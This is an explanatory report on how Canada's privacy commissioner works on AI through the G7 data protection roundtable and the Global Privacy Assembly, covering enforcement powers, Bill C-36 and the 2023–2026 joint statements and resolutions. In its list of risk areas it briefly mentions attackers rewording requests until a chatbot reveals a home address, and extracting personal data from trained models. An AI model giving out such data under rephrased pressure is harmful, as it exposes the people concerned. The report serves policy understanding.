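# The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in G7 and Global Privacy Assembly work on AI

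## The Canadian privacy regulator and the two international forums

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) is Canada's federal data protection authority (DPA), a public body independent of government that supervises how organisations handle personal information. Artificial intelligence falls within its remit largely because of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content after training on large datasets. Those datasets often contain personal information, and many of the companies that assemble them are headquartered outside Canada.

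The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) does much of its AI work with foreign counterparts. It belongs to the G7 DPA Roundtable, a yearly meeting of privacy authorities that issued a statement on generative AI in June 2023. It also belongs to the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), a worldwide association that elected the Canadian commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, as its chair in September 2025. The OPC also investigates companies itself, including OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in a case that ended in May 2026. Neither forum can order a company to do anything, and the OPC's powers are weaker than those of many other member authorities.

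### The OPC and its powers over companies

The privacy commissioner is an Agent of Parliament. As the law professor Michael Geist (2026) explains in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, the commissioner reports directly to Parliament rather than to a minister, and the Senate and the House of Commons both confirm the appointment by resolution. This independence from government matters because one of the OPC's two statutes, the Privacy Act, covers the federal government's own handling of personal information.

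The other statute is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which governs how private companies collect, use and disclose personal information in commercial activity. It generally requires a person's knowledge and consent, and it limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own private-sector laws, and their regulators often investigate alongside the OPC.

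A case under PIPEDA starts when a member of the public complains or when the commissioner, on reasonable grounds, initiates a complaint. During its investigation, the OPC can compel a company to produce records, and it can enter business premises, though not homes, to examine documents and question the people there. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), an official assessment of a bill that would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, lists these among the powers the new law would carry over.

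The investigation normally ends in a report of findings, which PIPEDA requires within a year. In the report, the OPC decides whether the complaint is well-founded and, if so, recommends changes. If the company has promised the changes but not yet made them, the OPC classifies the complaint as "well-founded and conditionally resolved".

The company may decline to follow the recommendations, and the OPC cannot turn them into an order or impose a fine. The remaining option is to apply to the Federal Court. The complainant can do this once the report is out, and the commissioner can do it with the complainant's consent, or without it if the OPC opened the case itself. The court hears the matter afresh rather than just reviewing the OPC's report, so the office has to prove the breach again. If it succeeds, the court can order the company to correct its practices and publish a notice of what it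 has done, and can award damages.

The OPC can also take the softer route of signing a compliance agreement with a company, and can ask the court to enforce it if the company breaks its promises. PIPEDA also provides for fines, but the maximum of $100,000 is trivial for a large AI developer. The fines apply only to a few offences, such as obstructing an investigation or knowingly failing to report a data breach, and prosecutors must obtain them in court.

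### What Bill C-36 would change

On 15 June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Parliament did not pass two earlier reform bills, C-11 of 2020 and C-27 of 2022. C-27 would also have created a separate statute on AI, which C-36 would not do, though the law firm Gowling WLG points to C-36's provisions on automated decision-making. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the new rules would bind foreign firms operating in Canada.

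The bill would give the regulator the powers it lacks under PIPEDA. According to a backgrounder from the Government of Canada (2026), the regulator could issue binding orders and impose administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Fines for the most serious offences could reach $25 million or 5% of global revenue, again whichever is greater. A developer with global revenue of $20 billion would face a maximum administrative penalty of $600 million. People harmed by a breach could also sue for damages once the regulator or a court had established it, as Insurance Business reported in *New federal privacy bill imposes penalties and data duties on insurers*.

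The bill would give these powers to a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which so far exists only as a proposal in another bill, C-34, on online harms. The Commission would take over responsibility for private-sector privacy from the OPC, which would remain responsible for the Privacy Act. One of the Commission's members would become Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. According to the Department of Justice Canada, this official would investigate and issue a notice of contravention, which could include a penalty and an order. The wider Commission could review the notice, and the company could appeal certain decisions to the Federal Court.

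Geist considers the transfer a serious loss of independence. Cabinet would appoint the Commission's five members and choose one of them as privacy commissioner, whereas both houses of Parliament must approve the commissioner now. Geist knows of no comparable democracy where the body that polices online content also regulates private-sector privacy; Britain and Australia each have two regulators that coordinate. He also asks whether the change could jeopardize the European Union's "adequacy" decision, which lets personal data flow from Europe to Canadian businesses without extra safeguards and depends on an independent authority. The Government of Canada responds that a double mandate would make regulation more coherent on subjects that involve both fields, such as age checks, synthetic content and children's safety. That is a fair reason for the two regulators to work closely, but not for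 Cabinet to choose the privacy commissioner.

Dufresne has been more guarded. In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), he welcomed the stronger enforcement powers and the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right. He noted the transfer without endorsing or opposing it, and promised to give Parliament his recommendations later.

The bill is still at an early stage. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed no second-reading activity by late July. On 1 December 2026, the radio journalist François Morin (2026) reported in *Le projet de loi C-36 à l’étude* that parliamentarians were beginning to study it. The Bloc Québécois, an opposition party, agrees with the bill's principle but objects that the commissioner would answer only to the government. If the bill passes, the act would still need a cabinet order to take effect.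 Geist (2026) predicted in a post of 18 June that setting up the new regulator would delay the reform until 2030 or later. Until the act takes effect, PIPEDA applies and the OPC enforces it.

The transfer would also affect the international work. The new act would allow information sharing with foreign states under certain conditions, so the Commission, rather than the OPC, would be the natural partner for a foreign regulator investigating an AI company. Neither the government's backgrounder nor the Justice Department's assessment makes clear who would then represent Canada in the G7 roundtable or the GPA.

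### The G7 DPA Roundtable

The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office convened the first roundtable in 2021, when the country held the G7 presidency. The roundtable brings together the data protection authorities of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, and the European Union, along with the United States Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency that takes part because the United States has no general data protection authority. The chair passes each year with the G7 presidency. It has gone from the United Kingdom to Germany, Japan, Italy, and then Canada, where the OPC hosted the fifth meeting on 18 and 19 June 2025.

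Although it borrows the G7's calendar, the roundtable is a meeting of regulators and not of governments. Its stated aim, as given on the OPC's page *G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable*, is a leading role in spreading high standards of data protection around the world. The members pursue it in three areas, each with its own working group:

- Data Free Flow with Trust is a phrase that Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, launched at Davos in January 2019. The G20 took it up at its Osaka summit that June, and the G7 has built its own work on it since 2021. The phrase stands for the idea that personal data should be able to cross borders without losing its legal protection on the way. The work consists largely of comparing the legal tools that companies use for transfers, such as standard contracts and certification, and looking for ways to make them compatible.
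- The emerging technologies group deals with AI, and its work feeds into the roundtable's joint statements on the subject.
- Enforcement cooperation covers contact between investigators, who compare experience and look for cases they might pursue together.

The roundtable publishes communiqués, statements and the occasional practical guide in the name of the whole group. Because it has so few members, it can agree on fairly specific texts. The OPC's *OPC leadership on AI and privacy* lists the 2023 statement and three documents from October 2024: two G7 statements on AI and a toolkit on AI in the public sector.

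### The Global Privacy Assembly

The GPA is much older and larger than the G7 forum. It began in 1979 as an international conference of privacy commissioners and took its present name in 2019. According to an OPC news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada elected to lead international forum* (2025), it now has more than 130 member authorities, as well as observers. It meets once a year, and its 47th conference took place in Seoul in September 2025.

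An executive committee runs the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) between conferences. The GPA's *Executive Committee* page lists Dufresne as chair and members from Bulgaria, Jersey, South Africa, South Korea and the Dubai International Financial Centre, all serving limited terms. Canada is the only G7 country with a seat. Working groups do much of the detailed work. One deals with ethics and data protection in AI, another with data protection and other rights and freedoms, and a third with international enforcement cooperation. Their work can also lead to texts other than resolutions, such as the joint statement on AI-generated imagery that the enforcement group coordinated in February 2026.

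The Assembly takes formal positions by adopting resolutions. One authority, often a member of the relevant working group, sponsors a resolution by drafting and submitting it. Other authorities comment on the draft, and those that want to support it publicly sign on as co-sponsors before the vote. Members then vote in closed session at the annual conference, and a draft they adopt becomes the Assembly's position. The sponsor has the most influence over the wording, while a long list of co-sponsors from different regions is a sign to other members that the text can work under different legal systems. In 2025, the OPC sponsored a resolution on human oversight of decisions involving AI.

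### What each text could make a company do

Suppose a company in California trains a chatbot on pages copied from the public web. The pages include forum posts in which Canadians discuss their illnesses under their own names, and nobody asked for their consent.

If the G7 authorities publish a statement that developers need a legal basis for using such data, the company has no new duty, because the roundtable was not created by a treaty and cannot make rules. The statement does help the company's lawyers predict how eight or so regulators will read laws that already apply. If the company ignores it, any consequence will come from one of those regulators acting under its own national law.

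A GPA resolution to the same effect would have more signatories but no more force. It would not bind the members either, so an authority that voted for it could take no action against the company without breaking any rule. The resolution also could not widen the law. If a country's statute exempts information that people have made public, the local authority must apply that exemption, whatever it supported in the Assembly.

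An OPC finding differs because it concerns a specific company and the facts of its case. The OPC could demand records of what the developer collected, conclude that it broke PIPEDA, and recommend that it filter out health details, delete what it holds and give people a way to object. The company would have to cooperate with the investigation, but it could reject every recommendation. Only a Federal Court order would then oblige it to change, which could take years of litigation. Many companies settle earlier, since a public finding brings bad press and gives complainants a basis for going to court. Under Bill C-36, the new regulator could order the changes itself and attach a penalty, and defying an order the Commission had issued after its review would be an offence.

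### Why regulators work together

With such limited means, the OPC has reason to seek help from other authorities, especially when a company is abroad. PIPEDA can apply to companies outside Canada. In 2007, in *Lawson v. Accusearch*, the Federal Court held that the commissioner could investigate an American data broker that had collected information about people in Canada. But the OPC had turned the complaint away because it could not compel evidence from a company in the United States, and the ruling did not change that. A foreign authority can compel evidence if the company or its records are on its own territory.

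Regulators usually make a broader case for working together. In *Opening remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, given at the 2025 roundtable, Dufresne (2025) argued that personal data moves around the world too fast for any one country to protect it, and that authorities have more influence together than alone. He added that shared standards also help companies, since a firm operating in many countries then faces more consistent demands. He also wanted authorities to pool expertise and staff, which matters a great deal in AI cases because few privacy offices employ many people who can examine how a model was trained.

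Dufresne cited the joint investigation of a global data breach at 23andMe, a genetic testing company in California, as evidence that cooperation works. The OPC and the British Information Commissioner's Office had announced the results the day before. The case is a good example of investigators sharing the work, but it is weak evidence for the value of joint statements. It also showed the difference in the two offices' powers, since the British office fined 23andMe £2.31 million while the OPC, with the same evidence, had no power to fine the company.

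## The June 2023 G7 statement on generative AI and the roundtables since

The third roundtable met in Tokyo on 20 and 21 June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three member authorities had already taken action on the company. Italy's regulator, the Garante, had ordered OpenAI in March to stop processing the data of users in Italy, the OPC had opened an investigation in the spring, and Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission had sent the company a warning in June. Schlegel (2023), of the German authority, noted in *G7 DPAs define priorities for the coming year* that the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) was the roundtable's first separate paper on AI.

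The record shows that the OPC joined in adopting the statement and at the time chaired the roundtable's Emerging Technologies Working Group, one of the two groups that were to follow it up, but not that the office wrote the text. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *G7 data protection and privacy authorities issue a joint statement* (2023), an announcement of 22 June, presents the statement on generative AI as a joint product. It describes the OPC as leading the group's work on de-identification and anonymization, which are ways of making data harder to trace to a person. In Tokyo, Dufresne reported on the working group's progress and sat on a panel about AI and privacy-enhancing technologies. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2023) lists generative AI as a subject on which the group "intends to collaborate".

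### Existing law and the eight areas of concern

The statement's most important point, in the third of its seven paragraphs, is that current law applies to generative AI even while governments write new laws for it. The European Union and Canada were both working on AI statutes in 2023, and a developer might have argued that it had no rules to follow until those passed. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a commissioner of the United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected that idea at a symposium in Tokyo the day after the statement. "AI is not a law-free zone," she said, according to *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023), an account by the Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that co-hosted the event.

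The authorities then named eight areas in which generative AI could put privacy at risk. The examples below do not come from the statement.

- Legal authority. A developer needs a legal basis for handling personal information, especially children's, in training data, in users' conversations and in the model's output. Suppose a mother describes her son's epilepsy on a parenting forum. The developer needs a basis for copying her post, for keeping what she later types into the chatbot, and for anything the chatbot tells a stranger about the boy.
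- Security. An attacker may get a model to reproduce a phone number from its training data. Attackers can also work around protective measures, for instance by rewording a request until a chatbot that normally withholds home addresses gives one out.
- Accuracy and fairness of the output. A chatbot might invent a criminal conviction for a town councillor, or a tool that summarises rental applications might describe people with foreign names less favourably.
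- Transparency. If an insurer uses a model to help assess claims, a claimant whose claim fails should be able to find out that it did so and how the tool reached its result.
- Technical documentation. Two years after a model's release, a regulator may ask which datasets went into it. Without records from each stage of development, neither the regulator nor the company can check whether the training complied with the law.
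- Individual rights. People should be able to see their information, correct or erase it, and refuse a decision with significant effects that a machine makes alone. Correction is hard in practice. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not technically correct errors, and offered deletion instead.
- Accountability along the supply chain. A clinic may buy a note-taking tool from a start-up that built it on another company's model. If a patient's name turns up in someone else's notes, it has to be clear which of the three must answer for it.
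- Limits on collection. A chatbot that suggests recipes has no need for the user's contact list.

The authorities flagged these problems without settling them, and they left the first, legal authority, the least settled. They did not say whether a company may train a model on public web pages without consent, or which legal basis would be sufficient. The Future of Privacy Forum read the statement as expressing concern that the processing lacks legal authority at all three stages. That reading is stronger than the text, which refers only to areas where risks "may arise". Regulators who apply such different statutes would probably have found it difficult to give a firmer answer.

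### The Italian example and the demands on developers

As an example of existing law being applied, the authorities cited Italy, where the Garante had temporarily suspended ChatGPT over a possible breach of European data protection law. The Garante lifted the suspension after OpenAI improved its transparency and its handling of users' rights. The Garante's vice president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, told the Tokyo symposium that OpenAI had published a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, given users an easier way to keep their data out of training, and let them request the deletion of inaccurate information. The Garante's investigation was still open.

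The case is good evidence that regulators did not need a new AI law to change a company's behaviour. It is less encouraging for Canada, because the changes followed a binding order, which the OPC cannot issue.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities said that developers "must" comply with existing law and "should" do three further things. The first is to practise privacy by design, which means dealing with personal information while designing a product, for example by removing names from a dataset before training rather than adding a filter after launch. The second is to record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of what a product does with personal information, what could go wrong and how the developer has reduced the risk. The third is to make it possible for the businesses that deploy their systems to meet their own obligations. For example, an online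 pharmacy that licenses a chatbot cannot delete a customer's conversation on request unless the developer has built a way to do it.

### Did the statement have any consequences?

The authorities partly restated existing law, but on privacy impact assessments they asked for more than Canadian law did. PIPEDA did not require companies to carry out these assessments, and in December Dufresne (2023), in *Remarks at the Privacy and Generative AI Symposium 2023*, was still recommending that Parliament make them compulsory for high-risk activities. A sceptical company lawyer could also object that nothing happens to anyone who ignores the statement.

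Dufresne discussed the statement before a House of Commons committee that autumn, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He called it "a call to action" and said that AI was not in a legal void, since privacy law already protected people and the regulators were going to apply it. He also pointed to the federal government's new voluntary code on generative AI, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) published in September. The code cites the statement by name, and more than a dozen companies and organizations had signed the code by December. The statement's influence here was modest, because both texts are voluntary and the citation appears in a passage about the risks of generative AI, before the measures that signatories promise to take.

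The action plan that the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities adopted in Tokyo was also vague about follow-up on generative AI. The authorities promised to collaborate, to contribute to discussions elsewhere and to "explore how best to protect privacy", but they did not commit to producing a document or set a date. The plan described two technical projects in detail: a reference document on de-identification terms and a case study on synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the patterns of real ones.

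The claim about existing law has held up better than the follow-up. Bill C-27 failed, so if the OPC had waited for new legislation, it would have had nothing to apply to OpenAI.

### Rome, October 2024

The Garante hosted the next roundtable on 10 and 11 October 2024, and AI was its main subject. This time the communiqué of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2024) records who led several of the texts. The OPC led a paper on terminology and co-led a statement on children with the Garante.

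The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Reducing identifiability in cross-national perspective* (2024) completed the de-identification project that the OPC had been running in 2023. It compares how the members' laws define three terms. The definitions matter for AI because a developer that trains a model on "de-identified" records may be handling personal information under one member's definition but not another's.

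Pseudonymization is the most consistently defined of these terms. An organisation replaces names with codes and keeps the key elsewhere, so anyone who combines the two can still identify a person. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and California all define the term roughly this way and treat the result as personal information. Anonymization goes further, since the data must not identify anyone even indirectly, and anonymized data generally falls outside privacy law. Quebec and Japan require the process to be irreversible, but neither asks for proof that re-identification is technically impossible. The British regulator considers that the same dataset can be anonymous in one organisation's hands and personal in another's.

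The laws differ on de-identification. A hospital might remove names and health card numbers from its records but leave birth dates, postal codes and diagnoses. Under Quebec's laws, the records count as de-identified if nobody can identify a patient from them directly, but they remain legally protected personal information. Under Ontario's stricter health privacy law, it must not be reasonably foreseeable that someone could identify a patient, even by combining the records with other information. Records with birth dates and postal codes might well fail that test, but records that pass it are no longer personal health information under the Ontario act. The official French version of that act adds to the confusion by translating "de-identify" as "anonymiser".

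The paper is a useful overview, but the authorities stated that it was not compliance guidance, and they did not agree on common definitions. The Canadian federal entry is also badly out of date because it relies on Bill C-27. The OPC and its partners used the bill's definition of de-identification because PIPEDA does not define the term.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on AI and Children* (2024) is more specific than the 2023 statement. It covers automated decisions that children and their parents do not know how to challenge, the use of children's data to train models, and manipulation. The authorities gave two examples of manipulation: a child may become attached to an AI toy or online companion and confide sensitive things to it, and other people may use AI to make sexual images that appear to show a real child. They asked developers to reduce the risk of addiction,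 to document their limits on children's data in training and on model outputs, and to consider building separate tools for children.

### The case for the regulators' own role

In the remaining Rome text, the *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024), the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities argued that governments must include them "by design" in any system for governing AI, and asked policymakers for adequate staff and money. Dufresne had similarly said in Tokyo that data protection authorities should be "front and center".

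The authorities had an obvious interest in asking for a larger role and budget, but they gave reasons for the request. Their reasons were that they act independently of government and industry, and that they already supervise a central part of AI development because personal data is at its core. They had also handled AI in facial recognition, tax enforcement, workplaces and schools. They also said they can catch a problem before it spreads because they can examine a system both during development and in use. They accepted that they would have to work with competition, consumer and communications regulators.

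Independence is the best of these arguments, and it applied in Canada, where Bill C-27 would have left enforcement of its AI statute to a government ministry, as Dufresne told the Tokyo symposium. The argument is weaker against a new AI regulator that is just as independent. The point about personal data justifies a role for privacy regulators wherever a system handles such data, but it doesn't give them a special claim to regulate a model that helps criminals write malicious software. The authorities listed the kinds of work they had done as evidence of experience, but gave no results by which to judge it. They also gave no figures with their request for money, though the need was plausible, since France's authority, the CNIL, had set up a department with data and computer scientists to monitor AI only in 2023.

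The Canadian government has not taken the advice, since Bill C-36 would reduce the OPC's role.

### Canada, June and December 2025

The OPC hosted the roundtable at Meech Lake, near Ottawa, in June 2025. It had by then handed the Emerging Technologies Working Group to the British Information Commissioner's Office. As host, the OPC set the programme, which included a keynote by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In his opening remarks, Dufresne repeated a promise from the Rome communiqué that the members would "assess, evaluate and, where appropriate, re-calibrate" how they worked.

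The joint statement that followed, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Promoting Responsible Innovation and Protecting Children by Prioritizing Privacy* (2025), differs in tone from the 2023 statement. It mainly argues that privacy is good for business, because people adopt new technology when they trust it and trust it when it protects their privacy. The authorities welcomed the statement on "AI for Prosperity" that G7 leaders had just issued, but AI itself appears only in a remark that today's children will be the first to grow up in a world strongly influenced by AI.

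The authorities asked companies to check whether they need personal data at all, assess the risks, choose designs that reduce them, make it easy for people to exercise their rights, and keep monitoring the results. They encouraged companies to do this even where no law requires it, so the criticism that they merely restate existing law does not apply. The criticism that the text has no practical consequences applies more than before, since Digital Policy Alert's *G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities adopted statement on promoting responsible innovation* (2025), an entry in a policy tracker, classes the principles as voluntary. The commercial argument is also weaker than the authorities made it sound. They offered no evidence that privacy raises sales, and they asserted that there will "always" be a practical way to reconcile a new technology with privacy, although some products make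 money because they collect a great deal of data.

The communiqué of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) put agentic AI on the working group's list for the first time. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The members met again online on 9 and 10 December and adopted an action plan for 2026, which places agentic AI under "horizon-scanning", alongside smart glasses and cybersecurity (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, 2025). They also agreed to work towards a shared repository of completed enforcement cases.

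Dufresne signed two agreements on the sidelines of that meeting, a declaration of cooperation with the CNIL and a memorandum with the Japanese commission. Both make it easier for the offices to share information, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner Dufresne concludes G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable* (2025). The agreements may be more useful to investigators than the year's joint statement because they give the OPC a channel to specific counterparts.

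### Paris, June 2026

The CNIL hosted the sixth roundtable on 25 and 26 June 2026. Dufresne attended both as Canada's commissioner and as chair of the GPA. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026) contains a short paragraph on agentic AI listing the members' concerns: the systems' autonomy, the growing complexity of the supply chain, automated decisions and the shrinking human role in them. An assistant that books a medical appointment, for instance, may read its user's email, calendar and insurance details and pass some of them to several other companies without asking the user at each step.

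The members promised only to keep sharing information about agentic AI systems. The law firm A&O Shearman's *G7 data protection and privacy authorities discuss key data protection issues* (2026) confirms that they produced no joint statement on them. Agentic AI had been on their list for a year by then, whereas they had issued a statement on generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release. The GPA did produce a resolution on agentic AI in 2026.

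The members treated deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, in a similar way. They discussed the spread of AI tools that create intimate images without consent, including images of children. They noted enforcement by "some" authorities and advice to parents to post fewer photographs, but made no collective demand of the companies that build the tools. The 2024 Rome statement had been firmer on this subject, asking developers to set and document limits on what their models may produce.

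The only separate statement from Paris was the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement for privacy-preserving age assurance* (2026). Age assurance means checking or estimating a user's age, for example before letting them into a pornography site. The authorities wanted services to collect only the information they need for the check, use the result for nothing else, and never use the check to track people. They also warned against using age assurance indiscriminately. The statement does not focus on AI. The members also adopted a British-led paper on children's privacy and connected home devices, and they welcomed Japan's work to set up the repository of enforcement cases.

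The FTC will chair the next roundtable in the United States in 2027, according to the CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026). Children's privacy is the theme most likely to carry over, because the FTC already enforces a federal law on children's online privacy.

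## The 2025 resolution on human oversight and other Global Privacy Assembly work

Four months after the G7 statement on generative AI, GPA members meeting in Bermuda adopted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) on 20 October. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sponsored the resolution, and the OPC was one of 19 co-sponsors. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Annual meeting of global authorities puts spotlight on privacy protection* (2023), the office also co-sponsored a companion resolution on AI in employment, which covered tools such as those employers use to monitor staff.

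The members welcomed the G7 statement and repeated its main point, that existing law already applies. They endorsed nine principles: a lawful basis, limits on purpose, data minimisation, accuracy, transparency, security, privacy by design, individual rights and accountability. They went further than the G7 authorities on several of these. Under the principles, developers need a lawful basis even for data that anyone can read online. Developers may train on personal data only if the system needs it, and only after an impact assessment. They should also let outside auditors test their models.

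Like the G7 authorities, the Global Privacy Assembly did not decide which legal basis is sufficient for training on public web pages. It says developers must identify one "where required under relevant legislation", which does little to help people in countries with weak laws.

The Assembly's follow-up was more concrete than the G7's. Members promised to enforce their laws in cases involving generative AI, called on each other to coordinate that enforcement, and agreed to share developments through the Assembly's AI working group. They also agreed to consider presenting an interim report at the 2024 assembly on the group's generative AI work.

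### The OPC's resolution on human oversight

The AI working group, formally the Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence, dates from a declaration the Assembly adopted in 2018. The French, South Korean and Hong Kong authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor co-chair it, and the OPC is an ordinary member. In 2024 the group decided to develop an agreed definition of meaningful human review of automated decisions, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Ethics and Data Protection in AI Working Group Annual Report* (2024). The OPC turned that item into a draft resolution.

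The Assembly had addressed human review before. In 2020 its members urged organisations to name a person to whom people could take concerns about automated decisions, and its 2023 employment resolution supported "meaningful" human review of employers' decisions. The OPC's task was to spell out what "meaningful" review required.

The Global Privacy Assembly adopted its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* in Seoul in September 2025. The OPC was the only sponsor and submitted the text on the working group's behalf. The 13 co-sponsors came from places as varied as Argentina, Bulgaria, Guernsey and South Korea, but none came from Africa. The British, German, Italian and Japanese authorities, which sit with the OPC in the G7 roundtable, did not co-sponsor it.

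The resolution distinguishes human oversight, which runs through the whole decision-making process, from human review, which happens afterwards and lets the affected person put their side. It lists six considerations that bear on whether oversight is meaningful, rather than giving a one-sentence definition. Together, these mean the overseer must understand both the case and the system, have the time and information to judge, and be able to change the outcome before it does harm. The list is open-ended, and "some or all" of it may matter in a given case. A company therefore cannot prove compliance just by addressing all six considerations, nor can a regulator prove a failure from one missing item.

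The definition has legal consequences where people have a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, as they do under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A lender might try to avoid that rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. The members consider a decision without sufficient and meaningful oversight to be fully automated, so the employee's click would not get the lender around the rule. This is probably the most useful point in the resolution for a European regulator, but it is less useful to the OPC because neither PIPEDA nor the Privacy Act contains such a right.

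### The six conditions in a benefits case

Suppose a government department uses an AI system to sort applications for a disability benefit. A woman with multiple sclerosis applies, and the system recommends refusal because she worked full time last spring. Her symptoms come and go, and she has been unable to work since June. A caseworker has to approve or overturn the refusal.

- Agency. The caseworker must be able to overturn the recommendation independently and without fear of repercussions. If every reversal needs a manager's signature and earns a reprimand, the caseworker does not have effective control.
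- Clarity of role. The department should tell the caseworker whether the job is to check a decision that the system has made, to accept or change a recommendation, or to decide afresh with the system's output as one piece of evidence among several.
- Knowledge and expertise. The caseworker needs to know that multiple sclerosis can relapse, and that the system handles fluctuating illnesses badly.
- Resources. A caseworker with 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. Meaningful oversight would take a lighter workload, the doctor's letters rather than just a risk score, some information about how the system was trained, and perhaps a telephone call to the applicant.
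- Timing and effectiveness. The check must come before the refusal takes effect. A correction three months later does not help much if she has already lost her flat.
- Evaluation and accountability. The department should judge the caseworker on how carefully they examined the file, not on whether they upheld the refusal. The department itself remains answerable for the result.

The OPC and its co-sponsors also wanted overseers to see only the personal information relevant to the decision. In this case, the caseworker should see the medical letters about her sclerosis but not, for example, her old counselling records.

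### How oversight becomes a formality

Even a well-trained caseworker may end up approving everything the system recommends. The resolution names two psychological reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's decision too much. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to one reference point, often the first piece of information a person sees. If "refuse" appears at the top of the screen, the caseworker may read the doctor's letter looking for reasons to refuse.

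The members suggested several precautions, including training on these biases, automatic escalation of high-risk cases, and a written record of overseers' decisions. They also suggested "secret shopping", in which an organisation deliberately feeds wrong decisions into the process to see whether anyone catches them. This is the most informative of the suggestions, because an agreement rate alone cannot show whether overseers are checking the system's decisions. If caseworkers agree with the system 98% of the time, the system may be very good or the caseworkers may not be reading the files. If the department plants 20 bad refusals and the caseworkers approve 17, they are clearly not reviewing the files properly.

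Under the 2025 resolution, organisations should require overseers to document their decisions, "particularly" when they reject the system's decision. The records are meant to reveal patterns of error and to catch overseers who introduce their own biases. But the requirement could backfire if disagreeing means filling in a form and agreeing takes one click, because a caseworker with six minutes per file would then have a reason to agree. A department could avoid this by asking for a short explanation either way.

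The members acknowledged that oversight cannot make up for a badly designed system, so an organisation has to decide first whether it should use AI for the task at all. They suggested examining samples where a system makes too many decisions too quickly for anyone to check each one. Sampling can show that a system is going wrong, but it does not help a person whose case was not in the sample. That person depends on being able to request a human review, which the members also endorsed for decisions that significantly affect people's rights.

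A more basic objection is that nobody can properly oversee a system whose reasoning is hidden. Dufresne told a House of Commons committee, in testimony posted on openparliament.ca, that the resolution was "somewhat of a response to the black box effect". Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal member, replied that neural networks generally work as black boxes and that nobody can undo this. Sari's point is a good one against any plan that relies on explaining the model. It is weaker in the benefits case, because the caseworker can compare the recommendation with the doctor's letters without knowing how the system produced it. It would be stronger if the system scored applicants on thousands of data points that no person could weigh.

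### What the members resolved

The members agreed on four actions:

1. They will promote a common understanding of meaningful human oversight.
2. They urge organisations to appoint competent, trained and properly resourced overseers, and to adopt technology and processes that make oversight possible.
3. They will share good practice through the AI working group and develop resources that help authorities promote these practices.
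4. They will keep promoting technology that makes AI decisions easier to explain.

Only the second is addressed to the organisations that use AI. The other three are tasks for the authorities themselves, without deadlines.

The FTC abstained on the human oversight resolution, and the published text gives no reason. It also abstained on the Assembly's other AI resolution that year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) reports that these were the only abstentions in the public documents. The FTC had joined the G7 statement in 2023, and that year's GPA resolution on generative AI records no abstention, so American support for joint positions on AI seems to have weakened. This matters because many of the large developers are American.

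### Personal data in AI training

The other AI resolution from Seoul, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), concerns an earlier stage, when developers gather data and train a model. The Australian regulator led it, and the OPC was one of 15 co-sponsors. Much of the resolution repeats the principles of 2023, but it is firmer on public data. Under the resolution, the fact that data is publicly available does not automatically make it lawful to train on, and developers must consider what people would reasonably expect. For example, someone who posts in a support group for gamblers may expect other gamblers to read the post, but probably doesn't expect a company to use it to build a chatbot.

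The members also addressed the reuse of personal data. For example, a company that collected photographs to store for customers may train a model on them only if the new use is compatible with the original one, the customer agrees, or the law authorises it. Developers should consider whether they can train the model without personal data, and should guard against attempts to extract such data from the finished model. The members were concerned about distillation, in which a developer takes data, sometimes including personal data, from an existing model.

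The Assembly's members resolved to treat training AI models on personal data as subject to existing and emerging privacy law, to promote the principles to policymakers and international bodies, to coordinate enforcement, and to share what they learn. As part of the first commitment, the resolution states that everyone who trains models on personal data "must adhere" to the principles. The resolution is not binding, so they are obliged to do so only where national law already requires the same thing.

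The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the Assembly adopted seven resolutions on a wide range of subjects in 2023 and five in 2024, but only three in 2025, mostly about AI and each on a narrower question. The Forum also noted that the members said nothing about regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, or about the push in many countries to simplify regulation.

### Dufresne as chair

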